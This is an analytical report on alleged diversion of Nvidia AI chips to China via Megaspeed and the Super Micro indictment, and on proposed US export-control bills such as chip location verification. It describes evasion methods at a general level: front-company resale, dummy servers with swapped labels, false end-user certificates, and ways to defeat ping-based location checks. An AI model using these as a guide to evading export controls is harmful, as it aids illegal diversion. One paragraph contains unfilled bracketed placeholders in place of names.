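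These assessments leave room for smaller leaks. If she learned which customers would get scarce servers first, that might seem trivial to an intelligence analyst but would matter to Megaspeed's managers. Jensen Huang told senators that he had not left his phone or laptop with her unsupervised, but that he needed to be more careful and now has new devices. Forensic examination of the old ones might show whether anyone had copied files or installed spying software, though not what the two said over dinner. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, announced that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia's shareholders have also sued over the company's failure to disclose the relationship, and their lawyers could obtain some of those records in court.

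The evidence on sales is mixed. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, while the affair was still going on, so if Alice Huang's task was to keep the chips coming, she had failed by then. But Jensen Huang had known of the government's investigation since 2024, and Nvidia did not ban sales to the company until the following June. Investigators should compare that delay with how quickly Nvidia acted against other suspect customers. If it was just as slow with them, the delay was company habit, but if it acted faster, the relationship becomes a more plausible explanation. American intelligence agencies are still examining whether the affair influenced the alleged smuggling.

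Her call from Singapore is the clearest known case of the relationship leading [Company] to act. [CEO] testified that he and [Executive] had discussed her detention before [Executive] telephoned Commerce. [Company] had already barred her company by then, so [Executive] was not simply protecting a large account. He might have wanted to know how much legal trouble [Company] was in, or [CEO] might have wanted news of a woman he was seeing. Her reported contact with the MSS officer had begun by that time, but nothing public suggests that the officer was involved in the call.

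The largest claim is that Alice Huang changed U.S. policy on chip exports. Tatlow calls the affair a massive intelligence coup because an MSS asset may have been only a step or two from Trump while his administration was relaxing the chip controls. Trump's decisions to allow H20 and H200 sales both came during the affair, but Nvidia's commercial interest and Trump's wish for a share of the revenue could explain them without her. To show that she changed the policy, someone would need to identify something Nvidia asked for, or the government granted, that those motives don't explain.

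The closest thing to an example is in Huang's own testimony. He said that after she resigned from Megaspeed, she spoke to a team of Nvidia executives and was interested in working for the company. She thought its position in China "really needed to be enhanced". He thought some of her ideas were good and passed them on to his staff. An intelligence service would have wanted someone inside Nvidia's China business, but any job applicant with her background would have made the same pitch.

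He insisted that the affair was over by the time she approached the executives. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, while he says the affair lasted into 2026, so both can be right only if she approached them several months after leaving. Nvidia's calendars and emails would show when they spoke and whether anyone acted on her ideas.

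## How restricted Nvidia chips reach China, and how many

Restricted chips can reach China without help from anyone close to Jensen Huang. Outsiders can learn far more about those shipments, from court papers, customs data and company records, than about Alice Huang's contacts with the MSS. A smuggler needs a company in a third country to place the order, paperwork that names a false end user, and something to show anyone who comes to check. A developer can use the chips without any of these by renting servers abroad.

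### Resale through a third country

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and other intermediaries rather than directly to end users, according to Tom's Hardware. Server makers build the chips into machines and sell those. The company that fills in the export papers may therefore be two or three sales away from Nvidia.

The Super Micro case shows how smugglers can use that distance. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an indictment of three men, which federal prosecutors unsealed on 19 March 2026. Yih-Shyan Liaw is a co-founder and board member of an American server manufacturer, Ruei-Tsang Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun is a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer. Super Micro said it was not a defendant and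 had cooperated, according to a Reuters report by Singh, Freifeld and Nellis.

Prosecutors allege that the scheme worked like this:

1. Brokers found customers in China. Liaw and Chang then told executives of a company in Southeast Asia which servers to order in its own name.
2. The manufacturer assembled the servers, often in the United States, and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan.
3. The servers went on to the Southeast Asian company, which was the end user on paper.
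4. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes.
5. The boxes went to China, without a licence.

The conspirators also had to deceive the manufacturer, whose staff decided which customers got the servers. They allegedly gave it false records showing that the Southeast Asian company would use the machines itself.

Prosecutors said that company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and that "massive quantities" went to China. They put a price only on the shipments between late April and mid-May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million. Singh and her colleagues wrote that the three men were charged with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of technology. The true total could be close to that, but the Justice Department's announcement doesn't establish it.

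### Staged inspections

Once the servers had gone to China, the company had only thousands of nonworking dummies to show auditors. The defendants allegedly set these up in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's compliance staff and reused some for Commerce Department inspectors. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to swap the labels before the second visit.

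The trick works because people usually check stock by counting boxes and comparing serial numbers with a list, and a smuggler can move the labels that carry those numbers. Switching on a random sample of the servers would have exposed the fraud, but that takes time, power and cabling, and a warehouse may have little power or cabling.

All three men face charges of conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The charges are accusations, and Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced them.

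### False end users

A second case from March 2026 is often cited with the wrong numbers. The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026) describes a plot by two Americans and a Chinese national to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That would be more than $280,000 a chip, which is far too high a price.

The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* gives different figures. In October 2023, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California company, supposedly for a firm in Thailand. 600 of them contained a controlled chip. Servers of this kind commonly hold eight, so the order may have covered as many as 4,800 controlled chips. The sale never went through, so no chips from it reached China. The editorial therefore probably understates the number of chips ordered,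 and it omits that the plot failed.

To make the order look real, English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China. Months earlier, one of his alleged partners, Matthew Kelly, had told him a supplier wanted more details about his company, its customers and its revenue. English replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier. When Kelly later drafted a message to recruit more partners, the third defendant, Stanley Yi Zheng, told him: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA."

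Ordinary checks seem to have stopped them. In January 2024, the seller noticed that Zheng's company was Chinese and thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai firm was copied on an email about its own order. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the Thai end user. By then, English had paid more than $20 million.

That April he tried again to buy from the same seller, asking for 500 servers on behalf of another Thai company. This deal also failed, but a refusal does little to deter a smuggler who can return under a new name three months later, and not every seller will be as attentive.

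The alleged motive in both cases was money. Kelly's draft promised "millions of dollars in profits per order". In another case, prosecutors in Florida charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States, with conspiring to export Nvidia chips, according to MCAC's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The Chinese buyers in such cases may have had state backing, but the middlemen did not need it.

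Investigators sometimes lose track of the goods in transit. In March 2025, Singapore was investigating possible fraud over servers that had gone to Malaysia and probably contained Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025) quotes the minister K. Shanmugam as saying that Singapore did not know for certain whether Malaysia was their final destination. He had asked Malaysia and the United States for help. A false declaration in one country can be a crime there even if nobody proves that the servers reached China.

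### Remote access

A developer that rents chips abroad needs no false papers. It sends its program and training data to the servers, trains a model there for some weeks and downloads the result. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

In late 2025, US rules still allowed companies to rent AI chips to Chinese customers for use outside China, Thairath Online reported. However, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* notes that running such a data centre can be unlawful if someone does it on behalf of a Chinese company. The legality of a Singaporean firm's data centre could therefore depend on whether the firm owns the servers and chooses its own customers or is a front for a Chinese company.

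Senator Scott opened the 3 December hearing by listing "remote access workarounds" alongside chip smuggling, and mentioned Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to the transcript published by Hendrix. His list correctly describes how China gets computing power, but it blurs a legal difference, because a lot of remote renting broke no rule at the time.

### Megaspeed

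Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips, while the company says it operates lawfully. Its known business is renting out chips, which makes it hard for outsiders to distinguish diversion from lawful business.

Megaspeed began as 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company. Five months after the United States imposed its first controls on AI chips, the parent sold the subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, according to Thairath Online. Huang Le is Alice Huang's Chinese name. *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026) reports that she became managing director in March 2023, around the time the company took its present name, and left on 10 November 2023.

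But US officials say they interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left that August. She may have given up her board seat in 2023 but kept running the company, in which case the corporate register is a poor guide to who was in charge.

#### The purchases

The best-documented figure for Megaspeed's purchases comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. Thairath Online reports that from 2023 to November 2025 the company imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, containing around 136,000 chips. More than half were Blackwells, which Washington does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Castro and others use a later figure of $4.8 billion, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) gives a range of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion.

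The New York Times found in October 2025 that a Malaysian subsidiary, set up after the 2023 split, had soon bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products. It bought most of them from the American branch of a Chinese company that Washington had already sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military. The newspaper got this from ImportGenius, a commercial trade database that Nvidia's compliance staff could also have searched.

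Nvidia added Megaspeed to its "no-sell" list in June 2025, but the list directly controls only Nvidia's sales, so it matters who supplied the company. The customs data cover the next five months. If they show shipments arriving in that period, either someone else was still supplying Megaspeed or earlier orders were still being delivered.

#### The boxes

Press reports summarised by Castro say that Commerce officials visited a Malaysian site in 2024 and found hardware still packed. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), dated 16 November, does not mention that visit. The two departments say that American agents and Singaporean police made an on-site check at Megaspeed in June 2025, but do not say what they found.

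When Senator Mike Rounds asked Jensen Huang why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, Huang said that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to show "some of the boxes" during Nvidia's own inspections (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Engineers often call a server a "box", so he may have meant servers rather than packaging.

These are probably three separate occasions, and they don't confirm one another. Boxed servers are suspicious but not conclusive, because when chips are scarce, a company may buy as many as it can and then wait months for a building with enough electricity.

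#### The gap between imports and data centres

Bloomberg tried a more systematic test in December 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, it compared the hardware Megaspeed had imported with the capacity of the company's declared data centres and found a gap. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 136,000 chips need roughly 200 megawatts. If the company's known sites can supply only part of that, some of the chips must be switched off, running at an undeclared site, or gone.

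The test cannot distinguish between these possibilities. It also depends on a complete list of sites, and a company that rents space in other firms' buildings has no obvious reason to publish one. Crypto News Navigator reports from the same investigation that Megaspeed leased its capacity at many sites in Southeast Asia to Alibaba. The chips at those sites seem to have been where they were supposed to be.

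In April 2026, Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, replaced Megaspeed with another tenant at its computing hub in Malaysia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). If Megaspeed removed its servers, it should be able to show where they are now.

#### The inquiries

By November 2026, authorities in three countries were looking into the company or its trade.

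The US Commerce Department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. After the June check, the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. Nvidia's lawyer had reportedly approached the investigators by then. On 23 November 2026, the day Nvidia reinstated Huang, BIS filed a rule adding seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, including Megaspeed and its Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes one of the seven as a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba.

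Officials will normally refuse licences to supply the seven listed companies. BIS listed them because of "the significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to the rule as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). It did not say that any diversion had occurred, and the listing does not take away the chips Megaspeed already has.

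Malaysian police have been investigating since April 2025 whether smugglers used the country as a transit hub or worked through local proxy companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). The trade ministry is checking with customs whether Speedmatrix re-exported chips. The ministry has never cleared Speedmatrix or its parent company, Megaspeed, AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports. Export records could help show whether the chips left Malaysia, unless they were shipped under a false description.

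*What is Megaspeed and why are firms like it suspected of smuggling* (Ng, 2026) reports that Singapore is investigating suspected false declarations linked to server purchases. The home affairs ministry said on 31 October that its inquiries into Megaspeed were continuing. It has also said that police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences relating to the company, according to a headline accompanying Cheong's article. This does not rule out false declarations by the company, since police may be unable to prove that a particular executive was responsible for them.

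#### The denial

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Its chairman and chief executive, Tan Yong Pong, said on 12 November that the law firm it has hired would count all of Megaspeed's chips.

The lawyers' count could ruin the company, but if it matches 136,000 chips to working servers outside China, it would mostly disprove the diversion theory. After the Super Micro case, counting labels would not be enough. The lawyers would need to see the machines running and read the serial numbers from the chips electronically.

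### Purchases by military-linked universities

Nobody has publicly shown where all of Megaspeed's many chips went. Chinese procurement records do identify buyers, but they cover very few chips.

Tian and his co-writers draw on two Reuters investigations of such records:

| Buyer | Date | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | October 2026 | Two H200s, bought through a Chinese supplier |
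| Its cybersecurity school | January 2026 | Access to two servers with eight H200s each |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | July 2025 | One Super Micro system with eight A100s |

Both universities were already on the US blacklist. Commerce added Harbin in 2020 because it had tried to acquire American technology for Chinese missile programmes.

That makes 26 chips, 16 of which the university contracted to use rather than own. The A100 dates from 2020, and Harbin's eight together have about as much raw computing power as one Blackwell. Nvidia could sell A100s to ordinary Chinese customers until the autumn of 2022, so a Chinese dealer may have imported Harbin's legally and resold them years later. The resale would still have bypassed the blacklist, but it would not have involved smuggling the chips into China.

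The records matter even though the numbers are small, because a laboratory that designs missiles may need only a few good chips for a simulation. A control that stops 99% of the volume could still fail to keep chips from the military. But universities are unlikely to account for much of the trade, and the records can't be used to estimate a national total. The most secretive military buyers would not publish a tender.

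### Huang's statements in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion. Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records that same month. On 3 December 2026, Huang told senators that smuggling was happening.

When Senator Warren challenged Huang on his earlier denials, he answered, "It was not a lie", and said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips. But his denials in 2025 were about chip diversion in general, not only Megaspeed.

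Nvidia's position in December 2025 is harder to defend. A company spokesperson said then that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed and that its services were permitted, according to Crypto News Navigator's account of the Bloomberg investigation. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list six months earlier. The statement may have been literally true, since reluctance to show some boxes doesn't prove diversion. But investors and officials would surely have wanted to know that Nvidia no longer trusted the customer it was vouching for.

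Huang also told senators that the ban resulted from Nvidia's inspections. But according to the joint statement, it came a month after the government asked for sales records, which suggests that the request prompted it. Both may have contributed. Nvidia's internal emails from those weeks would show whether the inspections or the request came first.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips "to any customer it believed was diverting or would divert" them. That could be true even if Nvidia had never asked its customers about diversion. He added that no company can stop smuggling alone, which is fair, since much of the Super Micro scheme allegedly took place after the servers had left their manufacturer. According to NPR, he also told senators that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates "through media reports,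 just as you are". The New York Times had reported the Malaysian subsidiary's purchases 14 months earlier.

Huang's admission settles whether smuggling happens. He gave no figure for how much.

### From dollars to chips

Prosecutors and customs officials usually report money, while people who worry about China's AI models want to know about chips. The Megaspeed data include both, so they provide an exchange rate:

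$4.6 billion ÷ 136,000 chips ≈ $34,000 per chip

This price per chip includes a share of the cost of the server that holds it. At that price, the $510 million worth of Super Micro servers contained about 15,000 chips.

The result assumes that the alleged smugglers bought a similar mix of chips at similar prices. If they bought only eight-chip Blackwell servers at, say, $500,000 each, each chip would cost $62,500 and the number would fall to about 8,000. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", which fits the lower figure better, but the thousands of dummies fit the higher one. A range of 8,000 to 15,000 chips is reasonable for those few weeks. If all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China, the total would be about 74,000 chips at $34,000 each.

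The calculation uses what the first buyer paid. Chinese black-market prices would make it inaccurate because they include the smuggler's profit, so the same money buys fewer chips.

Chips differ in computing power, so analysts often convert counts to equivalents of the H100, the leading Nvidia chip of 2023. A Blackwell does about 2.3 times as much basic arithmetic per second as an H100. If half of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were Blackwells and the rest were roughly equal to H100s, together they would equal the computing power of around 220,000 H100s. Comparing raw chip counts from 2023 and 2026 will therefore badly understate the growth in computing power.

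### What prosecutions reveal about the total

The joint statement counts 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration who are accused of smuggling "billions of dollars' worth" of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that another Chinese national was charged in November 2026 over 917 servers. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300 chips.

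If the charges are true, at least about 8,000 chips went to China in the spring of 2025 alone, and probably many more over the two years of the Super Micro scheme. The cases also give more detail about the methods than satellite photographs or customs tables could.

Indictments can't show how many chips are smuggled in total, because nobody knows what share of the smuggling investigators find. If they find half, the real volume is twice what they have found, and if they find a twentieth, it is 20 times as much. A rise in indictments could mean more smuggling or just more agents investigating it.

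Charges also come late. English's order dates from October 2023, but prosecutors did not charge him until March 2026. Shipments made this autumn may not reach court before 2028. Adding up the dollar amounts in press releases would also count chips that never left the warehouse along with those that reached China, as the $170 million case shows.

### Estimates of the total

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published one of the few estimates of the whole trade in June 2025. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little is known about the trade. Most Blackwell chips shipped after 2024, so the estimate is out of date as a measure of smuggled computing power.

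An analyst can estimate the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first is to add up the known deals, from court cases and from dealers who boast to reporters, and multiply by a guess at how many deals nobody has found, so the result depends mostly on that guess. The second is to start with all the chips sold into a region and subtract those in known data centres, as Bloomberg did with Megaspeed. If the list of data centres is complete, the remainder is an upper limit on smuggling from the region, but it also includes chips in storage or sent to another country.

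Nvidia's billing figures don't show where its chips end up. In its 2025 financial year, the company billed $23.7 billion, 18% of its revenue, to customers in Singapore, but shipped less than 2% of its products there, as Caro points out. Customers used Singapore offices to handle their invoices, and Nvidia sent the goods directly to wherever they wanted them, including the United States, so the gap does not mean that $20 billion worth of chips disappeared.

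Rented computing power is even harder to estimate, because cloud companies keep their customers confidential and those customers can change from week to week. If all of Megaspeed's chips stayed in Southeast Asia and served only Chinese customers, this one company supplied China by rental with about as many chips as Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate for all smuggling in 2024, and its chips were better on average.

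## Would the proposed export-control laws stop diversion?

Commentators who want Congress to respond to the case mostly cite the same four measures. The Chip Security Act would make companies check where exported AI chips are. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to rented computing power, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would limit sales to China and let Congress block some of them. The fourth proposal is to give BIS more money and staff. A law that stops smugglers from shipping servers to Shenzhen may have no effect on a Shenzhen company that rents servers in Malaysia, and vice versa.

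### Where the bills stand

By 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills into law, but it was close to passing some of them as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, and lawmakers like to attach measures to it that might not pass alone.

The plan to pass export-control laws through the defence bill predates the scandal. According to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), dated 15 July, the Senate version of the bill was to include the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips, so it would not affect the diversion of finished chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) reports that lawmakers and advocates thought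 the Huang news had improved the bills' chances. On 9 November, Senators Warren and Banks called for Congress to pass them.

On 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Jensen Huang, Senator Scott agreed to attach all three bills. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying Scott had never signalled support for them before. Both chambers still had to vote on the final text, and the president had to sign it.

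Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who thinks Trump will have to sign because he wants the defence spending and money for the war with Iran. West slightly overstates his case, since Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, though Congress overrode the veto within days. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI and is also quoted there, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%.

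The sponsors still have reason to be nervous. Nvidia successfully lobbied against the GAIN AI Act in 2025 with White House backing, and Banks told Huang at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million on that lobbying.

The administration can act faster than Congress. It issued its new licensing rule for data centres and five high-risk countries on 16 November, and BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List a week later. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate committee has also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

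An administration can quickly drop export controls that exist only as rules. The Trump administration ended its ban on H20 sales after about three months, and in May 2025 it announced that it was scrapping a worldwide chip-licensing rule that Biden's officials had issued in January. The sponsors' best argument for a statute is that a president can't drop it at a chief executive's request.

### The Chip Security Act

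Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) on 15 May 2025. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists four Republicans and four Democrats as its first sponsors. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, leads the Senate companion bill, according to FDD Action (2026), a conservative-leaning advocacy group that supports the bill.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the committee used a voice vote, and Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who leads the bill with Huizenga, says it passed unanimously.

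The act's main provisions, according to the Washington Examiner, would require location verification for advanced AI chips, require chipmakers to report possible diversion to the government, and require the Commerce Department to study other ways to stop theft and misuse.

The bill's opening line, as reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025), requires the Commerce Secretary "to issue standards with respect to chip security mechanisms". Congress would therefore leave much of the choice of mechanism to Commerce, and the range is wide. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: facility inspections, company attestations, and signals from the chip itself, often called pings. Faisal describes the version for the defence bill in similarly loose terms, as "location tracking or inventory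 monitoring".

Attestation is the weakest, because it asks the suspect. Tommy Shad English allegedly signed a false one for his 750 servers.

If the indictment is right, inspections failed in the Super Micro case because the inspectors looked at labels. Inspections could be much more effective, without taking much longer, if inspectors switched on a random sample of servers. If smugglers had replaced 1,000 of 5,000 servers with dummies, an inspector who tested 20 at random would find at least one dummy 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99). The site would need enough power to run 20 servers, and the inspector, not the host, would have to choose them.

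A weak standard could leave Commerce enforcing checks that smugglers have allegedly already beaten. Most of the bill's supporters seem to have location pings in mind. Warren told the hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

### How a chip can show where it is

An AI chip has no need of satellite navigation, which works badly inside a steel building and is fairly easy to fake. The usual proposal relies on how long a message takes to travel:

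1. The chipmaker builds a secret key into each chip and keeps a matching public key.
2. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and measures the time between sending the number and getting the answer.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signature shows which chip answered. And because no signal can outrun light, the delay puts an upper limit on how far away the chip is. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so:

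maximum distance in km = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore queries a chip in a data centre in Johor, the neighbouring Malaysian state, and a reply arrives in 3 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A cautious regulator would allow for radio links, which are faster than fibre, by assuming a signal speed of 300 km per millisecond instead of 200. This would raise the limit to 450 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.

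Suppose someone moves the chip to Shenzhen. Cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay, so its reply takes 40 milliseconds. This shows only that the chip is within 4,000 km of Singapore. That range includes Shenzhen but also all of Malaysia, and the owner can blame the delay on a bad connection.

A second server in Hong Kong might settle where the chip is. If the chip replies to that server within 2 milliseconds, it is within 200 km of Hong Kong and cannot be in Johor. But smugglers control the connection at their end, so they can delay every reply to make the chip look further away than it is, though they can't make it look closer.

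The method is good at confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is, but poor at finding one that has moved. A rule based on it would therefore have to require owners to produce fast answers at regular intervals or explain why the answers had stopped.

### What the method misses

The biggest practical problem is that a chip can't respond if it has no power or if its owner keeps the facility offline for security. The hardware that inspectors reportedly found in boxes at Megaspeed's Malaysian site in 2024 would not have responded whether it was going to be installed there or shipped elsewhere. The standard would need a deadline for switching chips on, and a way to extend it for buyers who really are waiting for electricity.

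A smuggler could also try to extract a chip's key, so that an ordinary computer in Johor could respond in place of a chip that is training models in Shenzhen. If every chip has its own key, he would have to do this thousands of times, and physical attacks on modern chips are slow and expensive. A flaw in the software that protects the keys would be far worse, because he could use it on all the chips.

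Location checks also have smaller problems. Every millisecond the chip spends computing its signature adds 100 km to the upper limit on its distance from the server. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a response in well under 2 milliseconds to rule out China. Chips that have already reached China will not respond unless their owners install the software, which they have no reason to do.

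Even if location checks detected every diverted chip, they wouldn't by themselves stop those chips from being used. A chip in Shenzhen would keep working after it stopped responding to the checks. Engineers could design chips that shut down unless they receive regular permission to run, but many customers who would accept a location check would refuse to buy a chip with a remote off switch.

An alarm is useful mostly because it can stop later sales. Megaspeed imported about 136,000 chips in just under three years, an average of about 4,000 a month. If the company was diverting them (it says it was not), and sellers had cut it off three months after the first batch stopped reporting, it would have received around 12,000. The number might well have been lower, since companies like this tend to start with smaller orders. But a smuggler who loses one front company can open another, as English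 tried to do with a second Thai buyer, so the reduction would not be permanent.

### Cost, privacy and customer trust

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, who was a physicist before he entered Congress, says that when he went through the technical questions with Nvidia's people, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

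Nvidia has since given better evidence than Foster's memory that tracking is feasible. Faisal reports that on 30 November the company said it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, so Megaspeed would have been one. The industry can hardly claim that tracking is infeasible when its largest member requires customers to accept it. It can still argue, correctly, that software a customer installs is easier to defeat than a check built into the chip.

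The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the cost to the government at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, or a little over $2 million a year. That would pay for about ten officials, which may mean the drafters expected Commerce to do little of the checking itself. The cost to companies depends on the standard. Answering a ping costs almost nothing for a server that is already online, but sending auditors to hundreds of buildings would cost much more.

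The privacy concern is mostly about commercial secrets. A record of pings would show roughly where a company keeps its chips, how many it has and when they are on, which a competitor would pay to know. Commerce could limit the harm by having each owner keep the record and hand it over only when an investigator asks. The owner could then tamper with the record unless the checking servers signed each entry.

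The more serious objection is that buyers may not trust the chips. Nvidia's security chief argued in 2025 that remote controls inside chips would give hackers a way in. A customer in Europe or the Gulf may accept that today's software only reports a location and still worry that a later update will do more. China's regulators cited American calls for tracking when they questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025. Their distrust makes no difference for chips that the United States won't sell to China anyway, but other governments can become distrustful too.

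The bill's supporters think verification would make exports easier, because officials would approve more sales if they could check what happened to the chips afterwards. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a substitute text from July 2025, opens by calling for American technology to be "the foundation for the global ecosystem of artificial intelligence", which resembles Jensen Huang's own position. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a related argument when his committee approved the bill. He said that if the United States is going to export advanced chips, it needs confidence that the Chinese military won't end up with them (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

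### The Remote Access Security Act

American export-control law governs the movement of items, whether they are exported, sent on to another country, or handed to someone else in the same country. When a developer in Shenzhen rents a server in Johor, only data moves, and BIS long advised cloud companies that letting a foreigner use a computer did not count as exporting it.

The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, would fill that gap by adding remote access to what BIS may control. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored it, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate has not passed it as a separate bill, but Faisal reports that the AI OVERWATCH section of the defence bill includes language against Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, with the backing of Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican.

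The act would let BIS require a licence for renting, but would not ban it. BIS would then have to decide which customers, which chips and how much computing power to cover.

The November rule already addresses part of this problem, but it applies only when an exporter ships chips to a data centre. It did not cover chips already running in Malaysia on 16 November, so their owners could keep renting them out. Only a control on access itself would cover those chips, which matters because a single company has imported more than 100,000 of them.

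Castro objects that a broad law would create uncertainty for legitimate cloud services abroad and impose compliance costs on American companies. He has a point about a rule that covered every rental, since it would include customers that pose no concern to Washington, such as a start-up in Jakarta renting eight chips to run a customer-service program. BIS could address this by setting a threshold, for example by requiring a licence only when a company with a Chinese parent rents more than 1,000 advanced chips at once. The cloud provider would then have to check the ownership of a few dozen large customers but not thousands of small ones.

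A large customer could try to split its order among ten shell companies that each rent 900 chips. This would work for many uses, but less well for training a big model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly over very fast local connections. The provider would have to wire ten supposedly unrelated customers together, and that request should make it suspicious.

Front companies are a harder problem. A provider that signs a contract with a Singaporean firm may not know who funded that firm. This is the same problem as the false end user, except that no hardware has to cross a border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect.

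Developers can also avoid remote access by traveling to the data center. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained models on some 300 rented Nvidia servers, and taken the results home. If the law defines remote access as access over a network from another location, it does not cover an engineer working inside the data center. Drafters could fix that by controlling use on behalf of a Chinese company, wherever the user is.

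### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875, in December 2025, days after Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China. His committee approved it 42 to 2 the next month. Banks is its main advocate in the Senate.

According to Faisal, the version for the defence bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to stop a licence for other advanced chips. Castro says Congress would do this by joint resolution.

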